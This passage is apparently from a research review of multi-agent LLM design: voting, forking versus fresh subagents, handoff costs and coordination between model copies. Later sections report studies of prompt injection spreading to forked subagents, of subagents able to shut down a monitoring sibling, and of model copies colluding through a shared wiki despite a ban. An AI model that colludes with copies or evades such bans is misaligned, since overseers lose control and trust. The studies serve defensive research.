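Kohli found the same weakness in real judges. In his main test, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges would be expected to be wrong on about 0.02%. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and the roughly 94% predicted for independent judges. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Kohli attributes little of the shortfall to shared difficulty, but he measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, which can miss questions that are easy for people but hard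 for every model.

Agreement can be even less informative when the copies communicate. After two rounds of debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna's 30 Qwen copies agreed unanimously on 76% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Nearly two-thirds of those unanimous answers were wrong, or 48% of all the questions. Debate did no better than a control in which each copy reread only its own earlier answer, and the two accuracies were within two percentage points of each other on all three benchmarks.

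Some systems keep sampling until the samples agree strongly enough to certify an answer. In the version that Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe analyze, a running score starts at 1. Each new sample multiplies it by $1+\lambda$ if it matches the leading answer and by $1-\lambda$ if it doesn't, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If the model gives the leading answer no more than half the time, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With a shared prefix, this guarantee covers only what the model tends to answer after that prefix, so if the prefix makes a wrong answer likely, the system will certify that answer.

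The paper gives an example that varies the competition problem instead of the prefix. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its most common answer less than half the time on average, but the rule still certified an answer on 24% of the problems. Each certificate may have been accurate about the model's preference on that problem, but it isn't evidence that the model is consistent in general or that the answer is correct.

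The remedy is to collect votes from separate prefixes. If only the number of branches matters, one branch per prefix gives the most precise average. If prefixes are expensive, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's rule for the best number of branches from each is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

where $c_p$ is the cost of a prefix and $c_r$ the cost of a branch. For a prefix that costs four times as much as a branch and a correlation of 0.64, the rule gives 1.5, and comparing the whole numbers on either side shows that two is best.

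*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids counting votes where possible. It groups similar steps from different agents' reasoning into a tree. Wherever the paths separate, another model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then picks the side with better support. This beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. It also correctly answered 65% of the grade-school mathematics problems in which the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. However, the method looks for errors where the paths differ, so the tree would not flag a mistake that all the branches inherited from before the fork.

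### Best-of-n and the problem of recognizing a good answer

Best-of-n succeeds if at least one sample is good and the scorer identifies it. With a perfect scorer, its success rate equals the chance that at least one branch succeeds. In the first example, moving the fork to after the choice of approach therefore lowers this rate by 21 percentage points.

Even when samples are independent, a system still needs a good way to pick the right answer. In the log of a small Llama model's 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer was right on only 45%, and was nearly as accurate after 64 attempts. More votes can even make the result worse. If a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the wrong one. Bay and Yearick conclude that the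 model's preferred answer sets the limit here, since the attempts at each problem were already independent. Before adding branches, which use compute that could go to longer thinking, a developer therefore needs to know whether the system can recognize a correct answer.

### Making branches differ on purpose

Independent branches waste some effort by repeating one another. A developer can reduce the repetition by making the branches depend on each other. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this without communication between branches and without changing what any single branch is likely to write.

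QuasiMoTTo represents all possible continuations as intervals on a line from 0 to 1. Each possible first token gets an interval as long as its probability. The method divides that interval among the possible second tokens, and so on, until every complete text has an interval as long as its probability. A random point on the line then selects a text with exactly the probability the model gives it. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to picking a separate random point for every branch. QuasiMoTTo's most effective version spaces $k$ points equally and shifts them all by the same random amount, with points that pass 1 wrapping around to 0. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, but the points can't bunch together.

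In the earlier example, a prefix leads a model to choose one software library 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Two independent branches choose differently 42% of the time. If the branches instead use two evenly spaced points, they differ 60% of the time, both choose the first library 40% of the time, and never both choose the second. Each branch still chooses the first library 70% of the time, so someone who watched only one would see nothing unusual. The correlation between the branches is −0.43, so together they give as precise an estimate of how often the model chooses the first library as 3.5 independent branches would.

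If one sample solves a problem with probability $p$, then $k$ samples have at most a $\min(1, kp)$ chance of solving it, however they are coordinated. Independent samples have a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance. With $p = 1/8$ and eight samples, the limit is 100% and independent sampling reaches 66%. On four kinds of puzzle, including mazes and sudoku, QuasiMoTTo came close to the limit and matched independent sampling with 25 to 47% fewer samples.

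The method also speeds up reinforcement learning with GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. In the example with equally likely approaches, that happens to 0.8% of groups of eight if the attempts fork before the choice and 43% if they fork after it. By making groups more varied, QuasiMoTTo reached the same success rate as ordinary sampling in half as many training steps on mazes and sudoku, though Li and colleagues had selected problems that the model solved only occasionally, where the method should help most. The method also introduces a small bias, because subtracting the group's average reward gives an unbiased result only if the attempts are independent.

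All these tests used models with at most 2 billion parameters and outputs of at most 280 tokens. In a long chain of reasoning, the same idea can be worded in many ways, each with its own interval, so branches that are well spread over texts may still repeat one idea. Spreading also can't undo a choice made before the fork. If eight branches inherit one of the two equally likely approaches, perfect spreading would raise their chance of at least one success from 78.5% to 90%, which is less than the 99.6% that ordinary sampling achieves when the fork comes before that choice.

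## Should a subagent inherit the conversation or start from a brief?

Forks inherit any mistake in the text they share, and sampling more of them doesn't remove it. A parent run can instead withhold that text by starting a subagent from a written brief, though the subagent may then lack facts that a fork would have had.

### What each kind of subagent receives

A fresh subagent in Claude Code starts with the brief, the project's standing instruction files, its own system prompt, and a snapshot of the code repository's status. According to Anthropic, it doesn't get the parent's automatic memory. Explore, a built-in subagent for searching code, doesn't get the standing instructions either.

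In Qwen Code, if the parent names a type of subagent, such as a testing specialist, that subagent starts fresh, with its own history and only the tools in its configuration, as Qwen's *Subagent* explains. If the parent names no type, the software forks the conversation. LangChain's Deep Agents toolkit starts subagents fresh unless the developer chooses a fork.

| Tool | Default | A fresh subagent receives | A fork receives | The parent gets back |
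|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fresh, but the model may start forks itself | Its own prompt, the brief, standing instructions, repository status | The parent's prompt, tools, model and history | The final result |
| Qwen Code | Fork | Its own prompt and tools, and the task | The parent's prompt, tools and history | A placeholder at once for a fork, or a result and summary from a fresh subagent |
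| Deep Agents | Fresh | The task description | The parent's whole state and the task | The final message |

A fork also has to be told that it is no longer the parent. LangChain's software removes the parent's last tool call, which started the fork, and puts the task into a user message with a short preamble about the fork's role (Bengre and Curme, 2026, *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*). Otherwise the fork's history would show that it had just handed the task to another agent. Qwen's software adds a marker to each fork's history and will not fork any conversation that contains it. Claude Code also prevents forks from forking, although its other subagents can start subagents of their own, up to three levels below the main conversation.

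### What the inherited text costs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of 8 dollars per million input tokens, or 20 cents per million for text read from the cache. If a parent forks a 100,000-token conversation into three subagents, the inherited text in their first calls would cost 2.40 dollars without the cache and 6 cents with it. The 6 cents covers only reading the conversation, because the parent's calls already included the charge for storing it, and it assumes that the forks start before the stored copy expires.

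A fresh subagent can't use that copy because its system prompt and tools differ from the parent's, according to the agent framework Mastra. The table assumes that each fresh subagent needs 20,000 tokens for its brief and the files it has to reopen, and that storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, the standard surcharge in Anthropic's *Pricing*. It shows only the cost of the starting text, in dollars.

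| | First calls, no cache | First calls, with cache | 20 calls each, no cache | 20 calls each, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three forks | 2.40 | 0.06 | 48.00 | 1.20 |
| Three fresh subagents | 0.48 | 0.60 | 9.60 | 0.83 |

With the cache, the forks are ten times cheaper at the start. But every call sends the agent's whole context to the model again, so the forks' calls are billed for 100,000 tokens and the fresh subagents' calls for 20,000. From the thirteenth call on, the fresh subagents are cheaper. They can also run on a less expensive model, whereas a fork in Claude Code keeps its parent's. After 20 calls the difference is 37 cents, about the price of 9,300 output tokens. With caching at these prices, the choice should therefore usually depend on which subagent does the job better.

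### Long contexts and lost information

Some papers prove that a single agent with all the information does at least as well as any team that passes summaries. Others prove that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to two losses that different papers leave out. The attention tax is the extra mistakes a model makes as its context grows. The handoff tax is the harm done when a summary omits or garbles something the next agent needs.

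They measure both on a logarithmic scale. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, its loss is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, so the losses of successive steps add up. A loss of 0.02 multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98. Suppose each step adds $k$ tokens to the context, a summary has $s$ tokens, the loss per step rises by $\lambda$ for every token of context, and each handoff adds a loss of $h$.

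Compare a single agent with a chain in which a fresh agent takes over after every step. At step $t$, the single agent carries $k(t-1)$ tokens from earlier steps, while the fresh agent carries only the summary. The single agent's extra loss at that step is therefore $\lambda(k(t-1)-s)$. Averaged over steps 2 to $L$, this is $\lambda(kL/2-s)$. The chain wins when that average is greater than the cost of a handoff, which happens when

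$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, $k$ is 400, $s$ is 300, $\lambda$ is 0.000005 and $h$ is 0.02. The right-hand side is 21.5, so the chain does better at depths of 22 steps or more. On long tasks, the chain improves further if each agent works for several steps before handing over, ideally about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, or 4.5 in this example. If the model's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, $\lambda$ is zero and handing over never helps.

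### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a bookkeeping task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model. The agent had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions, each about 400 tokens long. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one and identified it only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handover note. In the divided version, each fresh agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions.

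The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% per transaction when its context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. Anchan and Sen measured the handoff tax by running twelve transactions on each of 100 ledgers, then running the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. They estimated a tax of 0.036 per handoff after correcting for context length. These measurements put the crossover at a depth of 10 transactions. They then compared both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths. They counted a run as successful if it handled every transaction correctly and every note preserved the balance. They excluded percentage fees from this test because a fee is wrong whenever an earlier balance is wrong.

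| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The fresh agents won at every depth, and no prediction was off by more than 9 percentage points. But all three depths are beyond the predicted crossover, so the test shows that fresh agents win on long ledgers, not where the lead changes. Resampling the data gave crossover estimates from 6 to 27. The predictions come from separate measurements, but Anchan and Sen did not fix them in advance, because they settled the details of their analysis after finishing all the runs.

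The notes also suited the task unusually well, because releases and reversals reached back at most twelve transactions and each note listed the last twelve. A parent that doesn't know which details will matter can't write such a complete brief, so its handoff tax would be higher.

### Where a fork falls in the model

A fork pays no handoff tax, but it carries the whole history through every step of its own work. If the history has $H$ tokens and the subagent's job takes $m$ steps, the linear version of Anchan and Sen's model favors the fork when

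$$m\,\lambda\,(H-s) < h$$

Forks therefore suit short jobs that are hard to brief. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.0000001 and the history is 100,000 tokens long. Carrying the history then adds a loss of about 0.01 per step. With the ledger test's handoff tax of 0.036, a fork is better only for jobs of up to three steps. If the brief omits something important and lowers the chance of success by 18%, a loss of 0.2, the fork is better for up to 20 steps.

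The result depends heavily on $\lambda$, which varies by task. In the ledger task it was about 80 times higher at short contexts than in this example. In another test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems, and the same model made no more calculation errors than without it. But as the prose got longer, the model more often omitted a closing line in a set format, which an instruction at the top of the context required. With the most prose, it omitted the line in 51 of 200 responses, although 47 of those still had the right number. A fork's context also has the user's original rules far back and a new directive at the end, so it makes sense to repeat the important rules in the directive.

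The measurement of the handoff tax also compares forking with starting from a brief, because a run that continues with the full history is in the same position as a fork. For this model and task, summarizing the history worked better than carrying it. Runs with the full history completed all five transactions correctly 81% of the time, compared with 90% for runs that started from a note of the length used in the main test. The history averaged only about 6,000 tokens, far less than in a typical coding session.

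### Jobs that need the whole conversation

Some tasks are about the conversation itself, so a brief would have to repeat most of it. *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses forks for this kind of work. Whenever an agent finishes reasoning and makes a tool call, the software forks four branches from the agent's full history. One checks the plan for doubtful assumptions, one recalls earlier constraints, one prepares for likely results, and one suggests alternatives. The branches write short, separate thoughts until the tool responds. The software then cuts them off and adds the finished thoughts to the main run's context.

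Sun and colleagues tested this with three models on three sets of tasks. The main run needed fewer turns on average in all nine combinations. Its success rate rose significantly in two, by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points, and didn't change significantly in the other seven. When the branches couldn't see the main run's latest reasoning, they wrote more thoughts per turn, but the thoughts were less useful, and success on a set of 150 coding problems fell from 52.0% to 49.3%. The drop was only four problems, and the study didn't include fresh subagents with a good summary, so it gives only weak evidence that forking was necessary.

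Forking with this method can be expensive when cached text isn't cheap. Four branches raised the cost per coding task by 66% for a DeepSeek model, whose provider charged one-fiftieth of the normal price for cached text, and by 152% for a Qwen model with no cache discount. The largest increase, 182%, was for a MiniMax model with an 80% discount, where the four branches tripled the amount of cached text it read.

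In the four combinations where Sun and colleagues could compare them, success rates were 2.2 to 5.6 points higher with branches than with a similar amount of extra reasoning in the main run. But these branches had different jobs, and the main run could use all their ideas, so the result may not apply to branches that all attempt one problem and then vote.

### Parallel samples or longer thinking

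For voting, Anchan and Sen compare $N$ samples with one run that gets $N$ times as much thinking. As $N$ grows, the vote becomes almost certain to fail on problems where a single sample is wrong more than half the time, and almost certain to succeed where it is wrong less than half the time. Let $F$ be the share of problems in the failing group, with half weight for exact ties. Longer thinking also stops helping eventually, at an error rate $\varepsilon_\infty$. With enough samples, the vote wins if

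$$F < \varepsilon_\infty$$

and longer thinking wins if the inequality goes the other way. This assumes that a single sample is right more often than not overall.

In one of their examples, a single sample fails 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce that to 8%. Suppose that all samples copy one result with probability $\rho$ and are otherwise independent. Then $F$ is $0.161\rho$, and voting fails less often than unlimited thinking if $\rho$ is below about 0.5. In other cases the correlation doesn't determine $F$, because two sets of problems with the same correlation can differ in how many problems most samples fail.

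A late fork can make $F$ very large, as in the earlier example, where the voters all inherited one approach and $F$ was 30%. A single run that thinks for longer would do better if it could reconsider the approach and get its error rate below 30%. A group of fresh subagents that each choose their own approach could also do better.

### Choosing a reviewer

The most common advice is to use fresh subagents for review. Bengre and Curme recommend forks for workers that continue an investigation, but warn that a forked reviewer may be "anchored" by the parent's diagnosis or expectations. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) similarly lists, as one of the main risks of such tools, a subagent inheriting the conversation it was supposed to audit independently.

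In the earlier date parser example, a fork that reviews the patch has already read that line 40 was the problem and that the parent corrected it, so it may look for mistakes elsewhere and miss the fault with 1900. A fresh reviewer has no reason to trust the correction, but it might approve a patch that renames a public function if the brief doesn't mention the ban on doing so.

Anchan and Sen represent this trade with two numbers. A reviewer would catch a share $q$ of errors if it had none of the author's blind spots. If it shares the cause of an error with probability $\rho_{gv}$, it catches only

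$$q_{\text{eff}} = q(1-\rho_{gv})$$

Suppose a reviewer misses every error whose cause it shares. A fork that shares the cause of half the errors and catches 80% of the rest catches 40% overall. A fresh reviewer might share the cause of only 20%, but if missing facts mean it catches only 50% of the rest, it also catches 40% overall. The fresh reviewer is therefore better only if its brief supplies enough of those facts to raise that 50%.

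Anchan and Sen call the idea that a fresh reviewer shares fewer errors "plausible and not established". They cite indirect evidence from earlier research on self-correction, which found that a model tends to repeat its error when it reconsiders the same evidence in the same context. This is a reason to distrust a fork's review, but it doesn't show how much better a fresh one would be. The right test would give a fork and a fresh subagent the same reviewing prompt and the same pieces of work, then count the errors each one catches. Anchan and Sen propose a test of this kind, but nobody appears to have published one.

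Two fresh runs also share their weights and many of their errors, as the repeated ratings in Zhang and Martinez's study showed. A fresh start removes the parent's mistaken text, but not the model's tendency to make that mistake again. Using a different model helps only partly.

The parent can also pass on its assumptions through the brief. In Claude Code, the parent writes the task message even when the user asks for a subagent by name. A message such as "confirm that the fix to line 40 is complete" would lead a fresh reviewer to the parent's diagnosis. A better brief would contain the user's requirements, the patch and instructions for running the tests, without the parent's explanation. After the review, the parent can use its own context to answer objections. If it later resumes the same subagent to check a revised patch, that reviewer is no longer fresh because its context includes its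 first verdict.

### Inherited instructions and permissions

An agent's context may contain text that an attacker planted in a web page, email or file. If that text includes instructions, a fork inherits them. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied this risk in three open-source agent frameworks and found that a single malicious instruction can reach every descendant where a framework copies the parent's whole memory. A narrow brief gives some protection, because the instruction reaches a fresh subagent only if the parent includes it in the brief.

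Correcting the parent doesn't correct subagents that are already running. Each forked subagent has a copy of the conversation from when it was created, so it may act on an instruction that the user has since withdrawn or that a security check has removed from the parent. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn items, which every subagent would check before relying on inherited text.

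They also found subagents with far more tools than their jobs required, and some that could shut down a sibling. An inherited instruction can do more damage when a subagent has such powers, particularly if the sibling's job is to monitor the others. The proposed remedy is to fix each subagent's permissions by role when it starts, and never let a parent grant a permission it doesn't have itself.

Software can restrict a fork by refusing certain tool calls while leaving its list of tools alone, since shortening the list would change the cached prefix. When a fork in Claude Code reaches the limit on nested subagents, the tool for starting subagents stays on its list, but using it returns an error. A subagent's stricter permission settings don't apply if the user has set the main session to bypass permission prompts, because the subagent then runs in that mode too.

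A subagent's report can also carry malicious text back to the parent. Claude Code labels reports as subagent output, scans them for passages that imitate system messages, and marks any it finds. Anthropic notes that this scan doesn't determine whether the content is malicious, so the parent's permission checks still matter.

### Matching the start to the task

The choice depends mainly on whether the parent can write down what the subagent needs, and whether the subagent would be better off without the rest of the conversation.

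| Task | Start | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a fix that the parent has diagnosed | Fork | Keep the job short and repeat the important rules |
| Record decisions from the conversation | Fork | Limit which files it can change |
| Try several approaches to one problem | Fork before choosing an approach, or start fresh | The starting text should not favor one approach |
| Answer a self-contained research question | Fresh | Name the question and the form of the answer |
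| Review finished work | Fresh, on another model if possible | Include the requirements and leave out the parent's diagnosis |
| Work in a session that has read untrusted text | Fresh | Check the brief and grant only the necessary tools |
| Do a long job with many similar steps | A series of fresh subagents | Pass on the exact state of the work |

On a long job, passing on a record of the exact state can nearly eliminate what is lost when one run hands work to another. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs, without error. Several runs voted on every move, and the system gave the next run the positions of all the disks instead of a summary. Most work has no such complete description, but a coding agent can come closer to one by handing over the current files, the test results and a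 list of open problems.

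## Do copies make matching choices without communicating?

Branches that can't communicate can still act together if each makes the choice that suits the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how people do this. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't arrange a place may both go to the main station at noon, because that choice stands out. Economists call it a focal point, or Schelling point.

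Copies of one model might agree for either of two reasons. They may have the same habits, and so give the same answer even when they have no reason to match or don't know about each other. Or each may work out what the other is likely to choose and pick that, which requires it to know or guess that it has a counterpart.

If two runs draw independently from the same probabilities, the chance that they match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options:

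$$M = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

In the earlier example with two software libraries, this gives $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%. For two different models with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the sum is $\sum_a p(a)q(a)$. If copies need to match, they should all always choose the same option. When they need to differ but can't tell themselves apart, the best they can do is choose uniformly among all $n$ options, which lowers $M$ to $1/n$.

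### Naming a city or a letter

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward to test whether answers came from habit or reasoning. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things in 12 categories, such as a city, a color or a letter of the alphabet. In one condition, participants could give any valid answer. In the second, they earned a reward only for matching an unseen partner, and in the third, only for differing from one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition, with no memory shared between runs.

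| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The copies matched 58% of the time when they had no reason to and 72% when they were rewarded for matching, so most of their agreement was habit. But the reward also changed what they chose. The models picked 1 in about 6% of answers when any positive number would do, and in 79% when they had to match. The rise in agreement probably understates the reward's effect, because the prompts for the two rewarded tasks also included an instruction to think thoroughly, and adding that instruction to the unrewarded task lowered agreement to 45%.

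The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time with no reward, 85% when rewarded for matching and 12% when rewarded for differing. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 or 93% of the time whatever the reward.

Copies were better than people at matching but worse at differing, which matters for dividing up work. They had alternatives available, since copies agreed only 12% of the time when Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. In the original task, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but copies still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. Raising the temperature reduced agreement in all three tasks, which helped when copies needed to differ but hurt when they needed to match.

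Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when copies had to match and fell by 2 points when they had to differ, although the models mentioned the copy much more often in their reasoning. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, and each question took a sentence or two.

### A quiz with a hidden meeting place

Matching answers matter more when they let copies pass information that their instructions forbid them to share. This kind of coordination is called collusion. Agents in real deployments used a public wiki as an unapproved message board. Tan, Olhava and colleagues then built a small game to measure how collusion grows with the number of copies (*More than Independent*, 2026).

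All the copies take the same four-question quiz, and each question asks what share of workers in a US state have construction jobs. The correct answers are random numbers, so no model could have learned them in training. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers, and each answer appears in half the copies' notes. In each round, a copy can add text to one page of a shared wiki, then read one page, then answer. The wiki has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt bans sharing answers or using anyone else's, and doesn't mention that the other players are copies.

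Every copy that needs an answer in a round has one chance to collude. Tan and colleagues count a chance as used if the copy reads the correct value on a page where another copy wrote it, then gives that value as its answer. The collusion rate is the share of chances that copies used, so a larger group doesn't score higher merely because it has more chances.

The average rate across five models rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, individual models ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. The two Qwen models differed mainly because copies of Qwen3-32B posted the answers they had in 3 to 7% of rounds, compared with 86 to 90% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

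In the first round, Gemma's copies used only two titles, "Construction Employment Share" 76.4% of the time and "Construction Share" 23.6%, each with the state's name in front. The matching formula adds the squares of these frequencies, which gives a 64% chance that two copies pick the same title. Qwen3-8B's copies spread over more titles and matched 30% of the time. A Gemma copy and a Qwen3-8B copy matched only about 5% of the time, because Gemma never used Qwen3-8B's most common title.

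### Mixed groups and the ban on sharing

Groups that combined Gemma and Qwen3-8B therefore colluded less than the average of the two models' separate results, weighted by their shares of the group. This held for all 11 mixtures that Tan and colleagues tried. If a fraction $x$ of the copies use title probabilities $q$ and the rest use $p$, the chance that two random copies match falls below the weighted average by

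$$x(1-x)\sum_t \big(p(t)-q(t)\big)^2$$

Mixing two models lowers the chance of a match unless both have identical habits. For an equal mixture of Gemma and Qwen3-8B, the chance falls from 47% to 26%. In a group with four copies of each, each model's copies colluded about as much as four copies of that model did alone. A system that mixes models may therefore contain several groups, each coordinating mostly among its own copies.

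The ban on sharing reduced collusion but didn't reliably prevent it. With 16 copies, it lowered the rate in 8 of 14 models, raised it in 2 and made no clear difference in 4. Under the ban, Gemma still colluded in 73% of chances and Qwen3-8B in 62%. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55% of chances without the ban and in none with it, so its copies could find one another but obeyed the instruction. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, hardly used the wiki even without the ban. More capable models didn't generally collude more.

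### Why pairs predict small groups

Copies can collude more in a larger group without coordinating any better. A copy that needs an answer reads only one page, but it succeeds if any of the copies with the answer has posted there. Let $\pi_s$ be the chance that one such copy has posted the answer under the title that copy $s$ reads. In a group of $N$, half the copies have the answer. If they act independently and nobody posts guesses, the predicted collusion rate is

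$$u \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-\pi_s)^{N/2}\right]$$

where $u$ is how often a copy uses an answer it finds, and the sum covers the $S$ copies observed looking for answers in games with two players.

For example, suppose 80% of the copies that need an answer look under a popular title, and each copy that has the answer has a 50% chance of posting it there. The other 20% look where nobody posts, and every copy uses what it finds. The rate is then 40% in a pair and 75% in a group of eight, and it can never exceed 80%.

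Tan and colleagues measured these quantities in pairs, then predicted the results for larger groups with a fuller version of the formula that allows for copies posting made-up numbers. The predictions are in brackets.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% (72%) | 93% (79%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% (56%) | 87% (75%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% (37%) | 46% (38%) |
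| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% (31%) | 42% (45%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% (2%) | 13% (9%) |

For groups of up to 16 copies, predictions were typically off by 1 or 2 percentage points, although the prediction for 16 copies of Qwen3-14B was 9 points too high. For 64 or 128 copies, predictions were typically off by 7 points, and most models colluded more than predicted.

### Precedent in large groups

In a large group, a copy reads pages that many others have already written on, and those pages can change its behavior. Tan and colleagues call this effect precedent. Some copies of Gemma needed the first answer and had the second, so they had read a page before they had anything to share. In games with 64 copies, these copies posted their answer 38% of the time if that page had 16 to 31 notes, and 68% if it had 32 to 63.

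A planned experiment confirmed that the page caused the difference. Showing pairs of Gemma copies a real page from a 64-copy game raised posting from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group. Notes with answers about a different state, which were no use to the reader, raised posting more than notes with the answer it had needed, so the copies weren't simply returning a favor. Gemma seems to have treated the notes as evidence that posting was normal there.

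Qwen3-8B departed from the prediction for another reason. In pairs, a copy that had the first answer often read a page containing only its own note, and 23 of 72 such copies then ignored the wiki whenever they needed an answer. None of the 28 that saw another copy's note did this. In large groups, almost every page had notes from other copies, so few copies ignored the wiki. Adjusting for this raises the prediction for 128 copies to 86%, close to the measured 87%, but Tan and colleagues found this explanation only after seeing the results.

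Two branches that never communicate can agree only through what they already have in common. Once they can write to a shared folder, early choices also influence later ones, an effect that a test of two copies would miss. The largest groups here included only models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off, so the size of the effect in stronger models is unknown.

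Tan and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the other players, calling them either "instances of the same agent" or "copies of you" with the same weights and instructions. In groups of four Gemma copies, the second wording raised collusion by 18 points over the first, but the difference disappeared in large groups. Under both wordings, over 90% of Gemma's first-round notes went to one title. So telling copies that the others had the same weights made them more willing to post but didn't change where they posted.

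### Copies with different roles

A common habit was enough in the naming tasks because both copies answered the same question. Branches with different jobs may face a harder problem, in which one has to interpret a signal the other leaves. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, study this with a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off, without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Either player can also quit for a small payoff.

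The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and the players have no chance to agree on which. If Bob interprets the signal correctly with probability $q$, signaling earns an average of $20q - 10$. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so signaling is better only if $q$ is above 75%. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and succeeded with copies of itself. Most other models did not give the light a consistent meaning.

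In this game, models did worse when told that the other player was a copy. GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that the other player was an identical instance. Otherwise, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so if the two animals are equally likely, guessing earns zero on average. Two smaller models that had almost always removed the wall also did so much less often when told about the copy. The models acted as if a copy would find the same meaning natural, but their choices as Alice didn't fit their choices as Bob.

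Newer models gave mixed results. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. But when the prompt included short, general advice against relying on arbitrary conventions, the models consistently chose to remove the wall.

Separate runs of recent models can coordinate well if they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs to play Overcooked V2, a two-player cooking game. Each run worked alone, could test its program only against itself, and was told to make it work with partners written elsewhere. On one kitchen layout, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 198 points when paired with themselves and 191 with programs from its other runs. Programs trained by standard reinforcement learning against themselves scored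 172 with themselves and 36 with programs from other runs. On a harder layout, where the players had to settle on a convention during the game, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 214 when its programs played with themselves to 177 with a partner from another run.

Hayler and colleagues also tested written programs, but they used older models that wrote each program in a single attempt. Chirra and colleagues changed both the models and the procedure, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. Their agents also had a chance to find strategies that don't depend on guessing the partner's habits, and a branch making a quick decision may not have that chance.

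### Cooperating with a copy

In all these games the players win or lose together. Branches can also have competing interests, as attempts in a rollout group would if each aimed for a high advantage. The standard test of cooperation when interests compete is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation between language models, found that recent models consistently defect when they play games of this kind only once.

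An evidential reasoner whose partner is a copy has a reason to cooperate. Suppose it believes that if it defects, its partner will too, and that if it cooperates, its partner will cooperate with probability $b$. Cooperating then earns $2b$ on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when $b$ exceeds 1/2. A causal reasoner would defect even against an exact copy.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation beginning somewhere between 60 and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 7 of 10 trials, and never above that. The models that cooperated mostly said it was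 in their own interest, and explicit reasoning that similar players choose alike became more common as the similarity score rose.

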